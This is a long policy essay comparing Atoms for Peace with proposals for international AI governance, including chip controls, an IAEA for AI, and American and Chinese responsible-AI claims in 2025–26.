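The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what he removed or weakened. Much of it concerned the nuclear-armed states, including criticism of their expanding and modernising their arsenals, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, and the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle the five to keep their weapons permanently. The weaker text still failed because delegates could not agree on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire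 any nuclear weapons". Iran had already accepted that duty under Article II, so they presumably disagreed over naming Iran alone.

The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association, in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), attributed the lack of consensus to references to Iran that the United States had insisted on, and criticised the five nuclear-weapon states for intransigence. The treaty still binds its 191 parties, who will hold the next review in 2031.

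Inspections in Iran have largely stopped. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% was 440.9 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it for almost a year and a half. The only Iranian plant they have inspected since the bombing is the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026.

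The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. After a June memorandum on ending that war, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites by November, when Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026).

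Iran has a real grievance, since two nuclear-armed states bombed plants that the agency was supposed to be inspecting. But Iran's safeguards duties do not depend on what the agency says about the strikes. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November. The four countries cited Grossi's repeated assurance that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out.

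The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran first declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began and had to cancel. They still do not know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

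## Proposals to repeat Atoms for Peace with AI, and the objections

Since 2019, several writers have proposed that the United States do for AI what Eisenhower did for nuclear technology, and have named their proposals after his program. Most of them describe Atoms for Peace as a bargain in which countries got peaceful technology in return for accepting controls. This describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the source of most of the proposals' terms, better than the speech of 1953, in which Eisenhower asked nothing of the countries that would receive the material.

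### AI for Peace and Chips for Peace

Roberts (2019) sketched an early version of the proposal in *AI for Peace*, written for a commission on AI and national security. Roberts, a political scientist who had worked on the treaty at the State Department, suggested sharing AI for farming and medicine with countries that agreed to controls on military AI. The controls might require a human to take responsibility for any decision to kill, and every system to have an off switch. Countries might also have to accept some form of monitoring.

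Roberts admitted that India and Pakistan had used technology from Atoms for Peace in their weapons programmes. He also conceded that AI code was "too diffuse and too widely available" for governments to build a system around banning its possession or transfer. That availability weakens his bargain, because a supplier can attach conditions only to something the buyer can't easily get elsewhere. In 2019 a country that wanted AI for its farms could probably get it without accepting inspections.

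Companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the most advanced AI models, and the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the supply chain. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed that these countries use their position to support three commitments. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly by restricting chip exports. The benefits would compensate countries for the burden of regulation, and a country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips.

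Countries could choose among cheap access to AI models, computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe warned that a country might take these benefits, leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. American officials had a similar problem in the 1950s with the training they gave foreign scientists.

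Both writers considered reputation. O'Keefe called it a moral imperative to use AI's gains to help the whole world economy, but he also expected the sharing to "legitimize" the scheme and compete with Chinese development programmes. Roberts noted that a Pentagon rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" in autonomous attacks let the United States "claim the moral high ground", and wanted officials to make it more specific. Neither mentioned the arms buildup during Eisenhower's programme.

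The US government has since used chips as leverage without adopting the rest of O'Keefe's package. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system for licensing chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). In February 2026 American officials promoted AI exports at a summit in India while rejecting global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that by July the administration was blocking even allies from the most powerful models.

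The United States tightened its controls on chip exports again on 16 November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify who is using their American chips. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These controls resemble O'Keefe's third commitment, but the United States has not offered access to chips in exchange for shared safety rules.

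### An agency and a treaty for chips

Belfield (2024) set out the institutions in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the nuclear agency, an International AI Agency would both promote the technology and check that nobody developed it unsafely. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that met the agency's standards could import large numbers of the most advanced chips.

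Governments would build this system in stages. As few as six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, could report who held the chips, and auditors would check the records at random. Later chips might also be built so that their location can be checked. A computer would send a chip a coded challenge and time the answer, which would arrive late if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Companies have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so Belfield expects a country cut off from supplies to fall behind soon. Suppliers in the 1950s had much less hold over a country that already had trained scientists and a reactor running on its own uranium.

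Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models in a joint project. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or single countries. The United States would then promote peaceful AI abroad while leading the largest project to develop it, much as Eisenhower offered reactors while the Atomic Energy Commission expanded its plants. But Belfield would have the leading countries accept the agency's standards and monitoring themselves, which the nuclear treaty does not require of the five nuclear-weapon states.

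He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. He also acknowledges that countries denied chips may see the arrangement as unfair, as many saw the nuclear treaty. He replies that existing export controls already shut some countries out, and that an agreement would at least set out how they could regain access.

Other writers have drawn on the International Atomic Energy Agency without working out how an AI counterpart would enforce its rules. Law and Ho discuss the nuclear agency's double mission to promote and control nuclear technology. In 2023, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, proposed an AI agency that could "take after" what it called the world's "Atoms for Peace" organisation.

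### A bargain that was also a Cold War strategy

In a 2025 series of blog posts introduced by *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Uppsala University researcher Sophia Hatz and a co-author describe Eisenhower's programme as both a bargain over peaceful technology and a way to strengthen American leadership and contain Soviet influence. They acknowledge that it sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. But their claim that the United States used its lead to make "binding commitments" on reducing risk goes too far, since Eisenhower did not bind his government to any limit on its arsenal.

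Hatz and a co-author see three obstacles to repeating the programme with AI. First, AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and researchers can't yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. Second, competition makes it hard for the leading countries and companies to promise credibly that they will put safety first. Third, restricting chips could deepen the division between rival countries and provoke the arms race it was supposed to prevent. The second obstacle is the closest to Eisenhower's problem, because he had to persuade other governments of his peaceful intentions while his own was producing more weapons every year.

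They suggest "if-then commitments" as a partial solution. Developers could continue until a test showed that a model had a dangerous ability defined in advance, and would then have to take agreed precautions. This would let governments regulate dangerous abilities directly instead of using chips as a stand-in. But the approach depends on tests that catch those abilities, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do. A model might pass because the testers had not found the right way to draw the ability out.

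### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, using terms that included "atoms for peace", and followed up references in the works she found. She sorted the 43 works into four problem areas.

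| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | Wartime secrecy and the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety work until the last moment |
| International security and strategy | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | The nuclear agency and arms-control treaties | Inspectors may find chips easier to check than software |
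| Domestic safety regulation | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz left out works that made no recommendations about AI or that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely enough. These are sensible rules for a review of lessons, but they probably excluded many short attacks on the analogy. The review therefore can't show how many experts accept the analogy.

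The works also include plenty of criticism: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Some also criticise the nuclear agency's record of enforcement. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts, warnings and a reason to take radical proposals seriously. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, she counts that as a lesson too. Almost any historical comparison would meet this standard, so her defence does little to show whether a particular one is right.

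None of the four areas is about publicity. One work examines how prestige drives competition between countries, but its example is the Space Race. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warns that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. Hatz names two works that draw on the setting of Eisenhower's speech, one by O'Keefe and one by Law and Ho. Both are mainly about rules and institutions. Researchers have paid much less attention to the exhibitions, the films or the arsenal.

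Commentators also cite the speech to argue for American leadership. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) opens with Eisenhower at the United Nations and argues for clear federal AI rules, partly to help the United States stay ahead.

### Chips and fissile material

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against these proposals on the grounds that suppliers can control a technology only if buyers need something they cannot get elsewhere, and that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Developers also keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips.

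Belfield makes nearly the opposite argument. Each of the specialised goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Controls on these chips would also cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as the one for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and about as much electricity as a city of a million people. A project of that size would be hard to hide.

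The two sides disagree mostly about how long the advantage will last. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computation, and accepts that his proposals make less sense if it does not. In 2024 he thought that chip smuggling was fairly small. Since then, American investigators have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, Megaspeed also supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips housed in South-East Asia. Unlike a bomb-maker, who must possess uranium, an AI developer can rent chips in another country, so controlling where chips go does not fully control who uses them.

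The critics also make nuclear control look easier than it was. AI Frontiers describes nuclear technology as dependent on scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials. But uranium ore was plentiful, and the hard part was enriching it or producing plutonium. Suppliers of fissile material also had to worry about smuggling, rival sellers and better enrichment methods, such as the centrifuges Pakistan used.

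### Civilian and military uses

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that both technologies need physical inputs that governments can restrict, but think the line between civilian and military use is much clearer for nuclear technology. They write that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have "no peaceful purpose". The same AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

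They overstate the nuclear side of this contrast, since some research reactors ran on weapons-grade uranium and European countries built a plant to reprocess civilian fuel. Still, inspectors could measure enrichment, and low-enriched uranium cannot be used to make a bomb without further enrichment.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as the amount of computing power above which a country could break an agreement. Inspectors would track the specialised AI chips needed to reach it and ignore ordinary ones. This is a workable starting point, but the amount of computation someone can do is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. As developers become more efficient, they can build equally capable models while staying further below the limit.

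O'Keefe admits that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Restrictions on them are therefore more harmful economically, since a country refused advanced chips may lose useful services across its economy. AI Frontiers adds that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, while AI usually becomes more valuable gradually. There is therefore no obvious point at which a government can say that another country has acquired a dangerous capability, though the essay allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence might create one.

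### Copying, theft and private companies

A trained model can spread much faster than a reactor. Klyman and Piliero point out that almost nothing can stop people from copying a model once its developer publishes it openly, and that people can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. Thieves could also steal the weights of an unpublished model. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of the think tank RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs.

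Nuclear knowledge spread similarly, through spies and later through published papers such as those at the 1955 Geneva conference. But readers of those papers still had to build a plant and make the material, while a stolen model is already a finished product, though its owner still needs chips to run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that anyone using AI to automate banned research would generally need both a capable model and unmonitored chips. Chip controls would therefore still help after a leak, but much less if the model could run on ordinary equipment.

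Some writers want to make AI models more widely available. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety, and also uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model of international oversight. Eisenhower's programme both shared nuclear technology and controlled it, so people can cite it as a reason to do either with AI.

Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two by governments. They think this makes AI harder to control, because a government cannot do so simply by ordering its own laboratories to stop.

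O'Keefe thinks his plan would work best if private companies did most of the development and governments regulated them honestly. He doubts that governments would be as strict with their own projects or with companies they considered important to national security. The Atomic Energy Commission illustrates his worry, since it arranged safeguards on exports while also making the warheads.

### Inspecting a data centre

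Nuclear inspectors count fuel rods and analyse samples. AI inspectors could count chips, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that they would find no physical trace of whether the chips had done permitted or forbidden work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an AI agency would copy the form of the nuclear agency without the knowledge that makes inspection possible, unless its designers solve this kind of problem.

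Supporters of chip controls have several answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity, heat and network traffic for signs of a large training run. The paper cites the more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities as a precedent for continuous monitoring. Engineers could also build controls into the chips. One design would make a chip stop working without a valid licence, and another would limit the connections between chips so that nobody could link enough of them for a large training run.

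O'Keefe concedes that nobody knows how well such devices would withstand a determined government, or whether countries would accept the cost. Technical progress alone would not settle this. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that delegates argued about most in the 1950s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that an AI agency would depend on its members' consent, as the nuclear one does.

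Nuclear inspection began as an incomplete system and improved over time, which gives the proposals some support, since an AI agency could do the same. But nuclear inspectors had time to learn because they started with small reactors that posed little danger, and AI developers may not give inspectors as much time.

AI Frontiers proposes abandoning the nuclear model and working through bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This might well produce useful rules sooner, but it would do less to stop a government that wanted to build something dangerous, which was the problem that led people to the nuclear comparison.

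### Which differences matter for branding

Most of these objections are about whether suppliers can control what they sell and whether inspectors can check how buyers use it. They are good reasons to doubt that an AI agency would work like the nuclear one, but they have much less bearing on whether a government can advertise a technology's benefits while building up its military use. For example, the uranium that American officials offered other countries in 1954 would have been the same tiny share of production even if uranium had been easy to copy or impossible to inspect.

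The branding comparison only holds if a government has a technology that other countries both want and fear, has some control over how much of it to share, and chooses to continue its buildup. AI can meet these conditions even if chips are a poor analogy for uranium. The comparison also doesn't depend much on whether AI makes a country stronger gradually or all at once, since a government can present itself as responsible in either case.

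The blurred line between civilian and military AI makes the comparison harder. For Atoms for Peace, historians can count warheads and compare the uranium offered abroad with the uranium produced at home. But a single data centre may serve both hospitals and the armed forces, so its size alone does not show how much of it belongs to a military buildup. Government contracts, military spending and decisions about who gets the strongest models would be better evidence.

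Private ownership makes it harder to say who deserves credit for AI exports. Eisenhower could offer uranium because his government owned it. A president who promotes AI exports is mostly offering products that companies hope to sell. Such an offer may be useful to the buyer, but it is weaker evidence of the government's generosity. Private companies also built the research reactors exported under Atoms for Peace, but the government leased out the fuel and paid part of the cost.

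AI work is hard to inspect, which probably makes it easier to brand as responsible. In 1954 the American government had to keep its production figures secret to prevent an awkward comparison. Anyone can now see a large data centre from the air, but outsiders cannot easily check what a government says about the work inside.

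## Responsible-AI claims by the United States and China, compared with the 1953 case

The history of Atoms for Peace suggests five questions about any government that offers the world a powerful technology while building up its own. An outsider can try to answer them without knowing officials' private motives.

1. Does the offer take anything from the military programme, or from work on the most advanced systems? In 1954 the United States offered other countries less uranium than it produced in three days.
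2. Has the government paid for the promised benefits and delivered them? By mid-1959 the United States had trained more than 1,000 foreigners, but had shipped only 0.6% of the uranium it had set aside for use abroad.
3. Do the conditions bind the giver as well as the recipient? Countries that received American reactors promised not to use them for weapons, while the United States accepted no limit on its own arsenal.
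4. Do controls arrive before the exports? The first agreements for cooperation took effect in 1955, and by early 1957 American officials had not yet carried out an inspection.
5. Who outside the government can check? American uranium production was secret, so in 1954 nobody abroad could tell how small the offer was.

The five questions are about whether a government has earned a reputation for restraint and care. A government can do badly on all of them and still help people, because a hospital benefits from medical isotopes even if the donor is building weapons at home.

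### What Washington advertises

Chinese officials openly claim a reputation for responsible AI, but the Trump administration mostly advertises American power. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The White House reasoned that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals.

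In 1955, American officials had the same worry about losing ground to Moscow, but they discussed it in secret meetings while Eisenhower talked publicly about medicine and electricity.

Eisenhower asked other countries to trust the United States, whereas officials now expect buyers to be trustworthy. In a statement, William Kimmitt, head of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, promised AI systems for "trusted partners around the world".

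In September 2026, the White House said that it and the Chinese government would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes as Trump's new preferred term. The Commerce Department has since renamed its export programme and is setting up what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the primary national gateway for exporting American SI. The new name emphasises the technology's power, so a government that mainly wanted to look careful would be unlikely to choose it.

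American policy still addresses AI safety. In the Action Plan, the White House admitted that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and recommended research on the problem. It also recommended testing the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House titled the plan "Winning the Race", though a government that wanted to brand itself as responsible could have emphasized this material instead.

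### How the Pentagon redefined "Responsible AI"

The American military had a "responsible AI" brand. In 2021 the Defense Department issued a memo on implementing "responsible AI", and the Department of the Air Force describes the accompanying strategy as guided by ethical principles. As late as July 2025, the White House wanted the Pentagon to keep refining its Responsible AI frameworks.

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, redefined "responsible AI" in its 9 January AI strategy. Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced the change with the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and told the department to use models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI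 services.

The blunter headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) goes a little too far, since the law, including the law of war, still limits what the military may do. But an AI company that sells to the Pentagon on these terms can no longer hold it to a stricter standard than the law, and the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows.

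Hegseth also changed how the department weighs speed against safety, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means whether an AI system does what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

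The strategy set up seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months. One, Swarm Forge, looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. Another develops AI agents to help commanders with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A third is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth ordered faster work on further projects in a classified annex.

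### What the export programme gives, and what it costs

The Commerce Department's export programme is the closest current counterpart to the reactor exports of the 1950s. Groups of companies put together what the department calls a full-stack package. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a package includes AI hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, and the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. The department had received 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department chose 33 groups in November.

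The chosen companies get faster export licence reviews, better access to federal credit and help from American officials in winning foreign customers, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. Under the International Trade Administration's notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, government representatives will present the packages abroad.

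All of these benefits go first to the sellers. Federal credit may make a package cheaper for the buyer too, but the American offer of 2026 is mainly an offer to sell, which is very different from the reactor grants and leased fuel of the 1950s.

The AI exports programme may add little to what companies would have sold anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy rather than just approve deals that industry would have pursued without it. The department chose the companies only in November, so it is too early to judge what they deliver.

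The American programme does not seem to take any resources away from the military, partly because a company can sell access to a model in Kenya and let the Pentagon use the same model, whereas a kilogram of uranium in a foreign reactor is not available for a bomb. Chips, electricity and engineers are scarce, so a government could give up resources it could use itself by reserving a share of them for other countries. The programme's published benefits do not include such a share.

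Eisenhower proposed moving material from military stocks into science, whereas American AI resources are, if anything, moving from civilian work to the military. Hegseth plans to take advantage of the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private companies are investing in AI. He also told his department to support and use a computing platform that the Energy Department is building under the Genesis Mission, Trump's science and technology programme, so that soldiers and weapons developers benefit fully. The Trump administration has not hidden the military connection, since it named the platform the American Science and Security Platform.

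### The American case for speed

American officials argue that staying ahead in AI is a way of being safe. In the Action Plan, the White House reasoned that American models are the most advanced, so their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have later. If testers find that an American model can help someone make a biological weapon, the government has some time to prepare before a hostile state has a similar model.

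Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November 2026. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Kimmitt said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that continued American leadership in AI depended on being able to export it to allies.

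The preview argument has merit, but it works only if somebody tests the models well and the government acts on the results. The Action Plan's passage on testing does not specify what should happen if a model does badly. The argument also includes no measure of how large a lead is enough, so officials can use it to defend almost any speed. And once an American company has built a dangerous model, someone may be able to steal it, which would shorten the warning time that the lead was supposed to provide.

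Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and thinks losing it would be worse than fielding some systems that do not work as intended. He may be right, but he gives no estimate of either risk in the unclassified strategy. A system that fails in battle could also hurt the side that rushed it into use.

### Rules for the buyer and rules for the seller

Most of the conditions in American policy apply to other countries. Export deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The Action Plan also asks allies to copy American export controls. The plan recommends responding to allies that sell rivals what the United States refuses to sell with secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

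Ten countries signed a softer agreement in November 2026, the San Francisco Declaration, to protect sensitive technology and its supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (观察者网, 2026), the State Department proposed five working groups, but the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding rules on exports to China. Some European governments worried that Washington's rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate technology.

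Signing the declaration did not exempt Singapore from American chip controls. The State Department announced the declaration on 15 November, and a day later the Commerce Department put Singapore on a list of five countries that need extra licences for advanced American chips.

Those licences were part of a new rule on data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The timing is better than in the 1950s in one way, since the United States already controlled advanced chips before it chose the 33 groups of exporters. But the rule came late, when Chinese companies were already renting American chips in other countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving the former head of Nvidia.

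American officials should learn more from the new controls about who is using the chips than about what the users are doing, which is what nuclear inspectors tried to establish. The White House also suggested using features in the chips to check which country they are in, which would have the same limitation.

In the United States, a Commerce Department centre is supposed to test advanced models "in partnership with" the companies that build them. The department also promotes AI exports and restricts chip exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, but the Commerce Department, unlike the commission, does not make weapons. At the Pentagon, the leaders of the seven projects report every month to the deputy secretary and an under secretary. Hegseth did not order any outside review.

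### China's offer

China's language is much closer to Eisenhower's. In *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi's hope that AI will "promote common prosperity and safeguard common security". He said China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to develop and govern AI well. When the ten countries signed their declaration in San Francisco, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups.

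China has also founded an international organisation, as Eisenhower proposed to do. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia.

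Indonesia and Brazil are also among the countries that now need extra licences for American chips. India benefited in the 1950s from making nuclear suppliers compete, and these two governments have a similar reason to keep a second supplier of AI.

China's most specific offer is Xi's pledge of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over the next five years. This compares well with Atoms for Peace in numbers alone, since the United States trained fewer than about 2,000 foreigners in the programme's first four years of courses and placements. But China's 1,000 places a year, spread over a hundred countries, come to only ten per country.

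The pledge would also cost China very little. If each training place cost $20,000, which is only a guess, the total would be $20 million a year. That is roughly 0.01% of the value of China's core AI industries, which Xinhua puts at about $175 billion in 2025. Training people also takes few chips and would not require China to share its best models.

The training may still matter, since skills were probably the most lasting American nuclear export of the 1950s. But Xi's pledge is less than five months old, and public accounts of it do not specify a budget, what the courses will teach, or whether trainees must promise anything in return.

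### The Chinese case for speed, and the missing military programme

Xi argues that a country can develop AI quickly and keep it safe if it writes the rules as it goes. China Economic Review reports that he promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI reliable and under control. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in May 2026 that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on development and governance.

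Chinese officials also treat slow development as a harm, because poorer countries could miss the benefits. Xi said that WAICO answered the call of the Global South, or developing countries. Guterres supported part of this argument in Shanghai when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

A wider membership would make the rules fairer, but it would make China's own AI programme safer only if the rules applied to that programme. Xinhua's report on the founding agreement lists aims but mentions no inspectors, limits or penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar weakness when it started, because it had no power over the largest nuclear states.

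The larger gap concerns the Chinese military's use of AI, which neither Xinhua's account of WAICO nor its account of Wang's remarks mentions. It is therefore unclear whether the promise to keep AI under control covers weapons or only civilian uses such as chatbots and factories. American officials often speak of adversaries with military AI, but they have an interest in making China look strong when they ask for money and weak when they defend their chip controls. Bessent, for example, said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips.

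### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments also agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for what would be their first AI talks under the Trump administration.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days in September. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both sides said afterwards they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. The Chinese government said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Some compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz points out that neither government had made clear what kind of incident would justify using it.

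Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

Bessent first said that under this agreement humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The first rule would require a person to take part in every decision to attack, while the second would let a general approve an operation in the morning and leave drones to choose their own targets all day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government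 has explained how the agreement will work.

It is also unclear how the agreement fits with the Pentagon's older rule on human judgment in autonomous attacks. Hegseth ordered officials to revise existing AI guidance to match his strategy, which does not mention human approval.

Compliance would be hard to verify even if the commitment were clearly worded. When the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, they could detect one another's explosions, but a missile strike looks much the same whether or not a person approved it. Each government would have to take the other's word or open its command systems to a rival. The Soviet proposal of December 1953 to renounce nuclear weapons would also have been hard to verify.

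Still, the Shenzhen agreement has one advantage over the other American and Chinese offers: it would restrict the military of the country making the promise. It is also a better start than Eisenhower had, since the Soviet Union rejected his fuel bank within five months. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

### The answers side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that the public record does not give an answer.

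| Question | United States, 2025–26 | China, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the offer take anything from military or frontier work? | No sign of it. Companies sell the packages, and the Department of War plans to use civilian investment and the Genesis Mission platform. | Very little in training, with 1,000 places a year. Whether China will share scarce chips or its best models is unknown. |
| Are the benefits funded and delivered? | Partly funded. Baker Botts lists federal credit, but it goes to sellers. Deliveries by the 33 groups are unknown. | Pledged in July 2026. Budget and delivery are unknown. |
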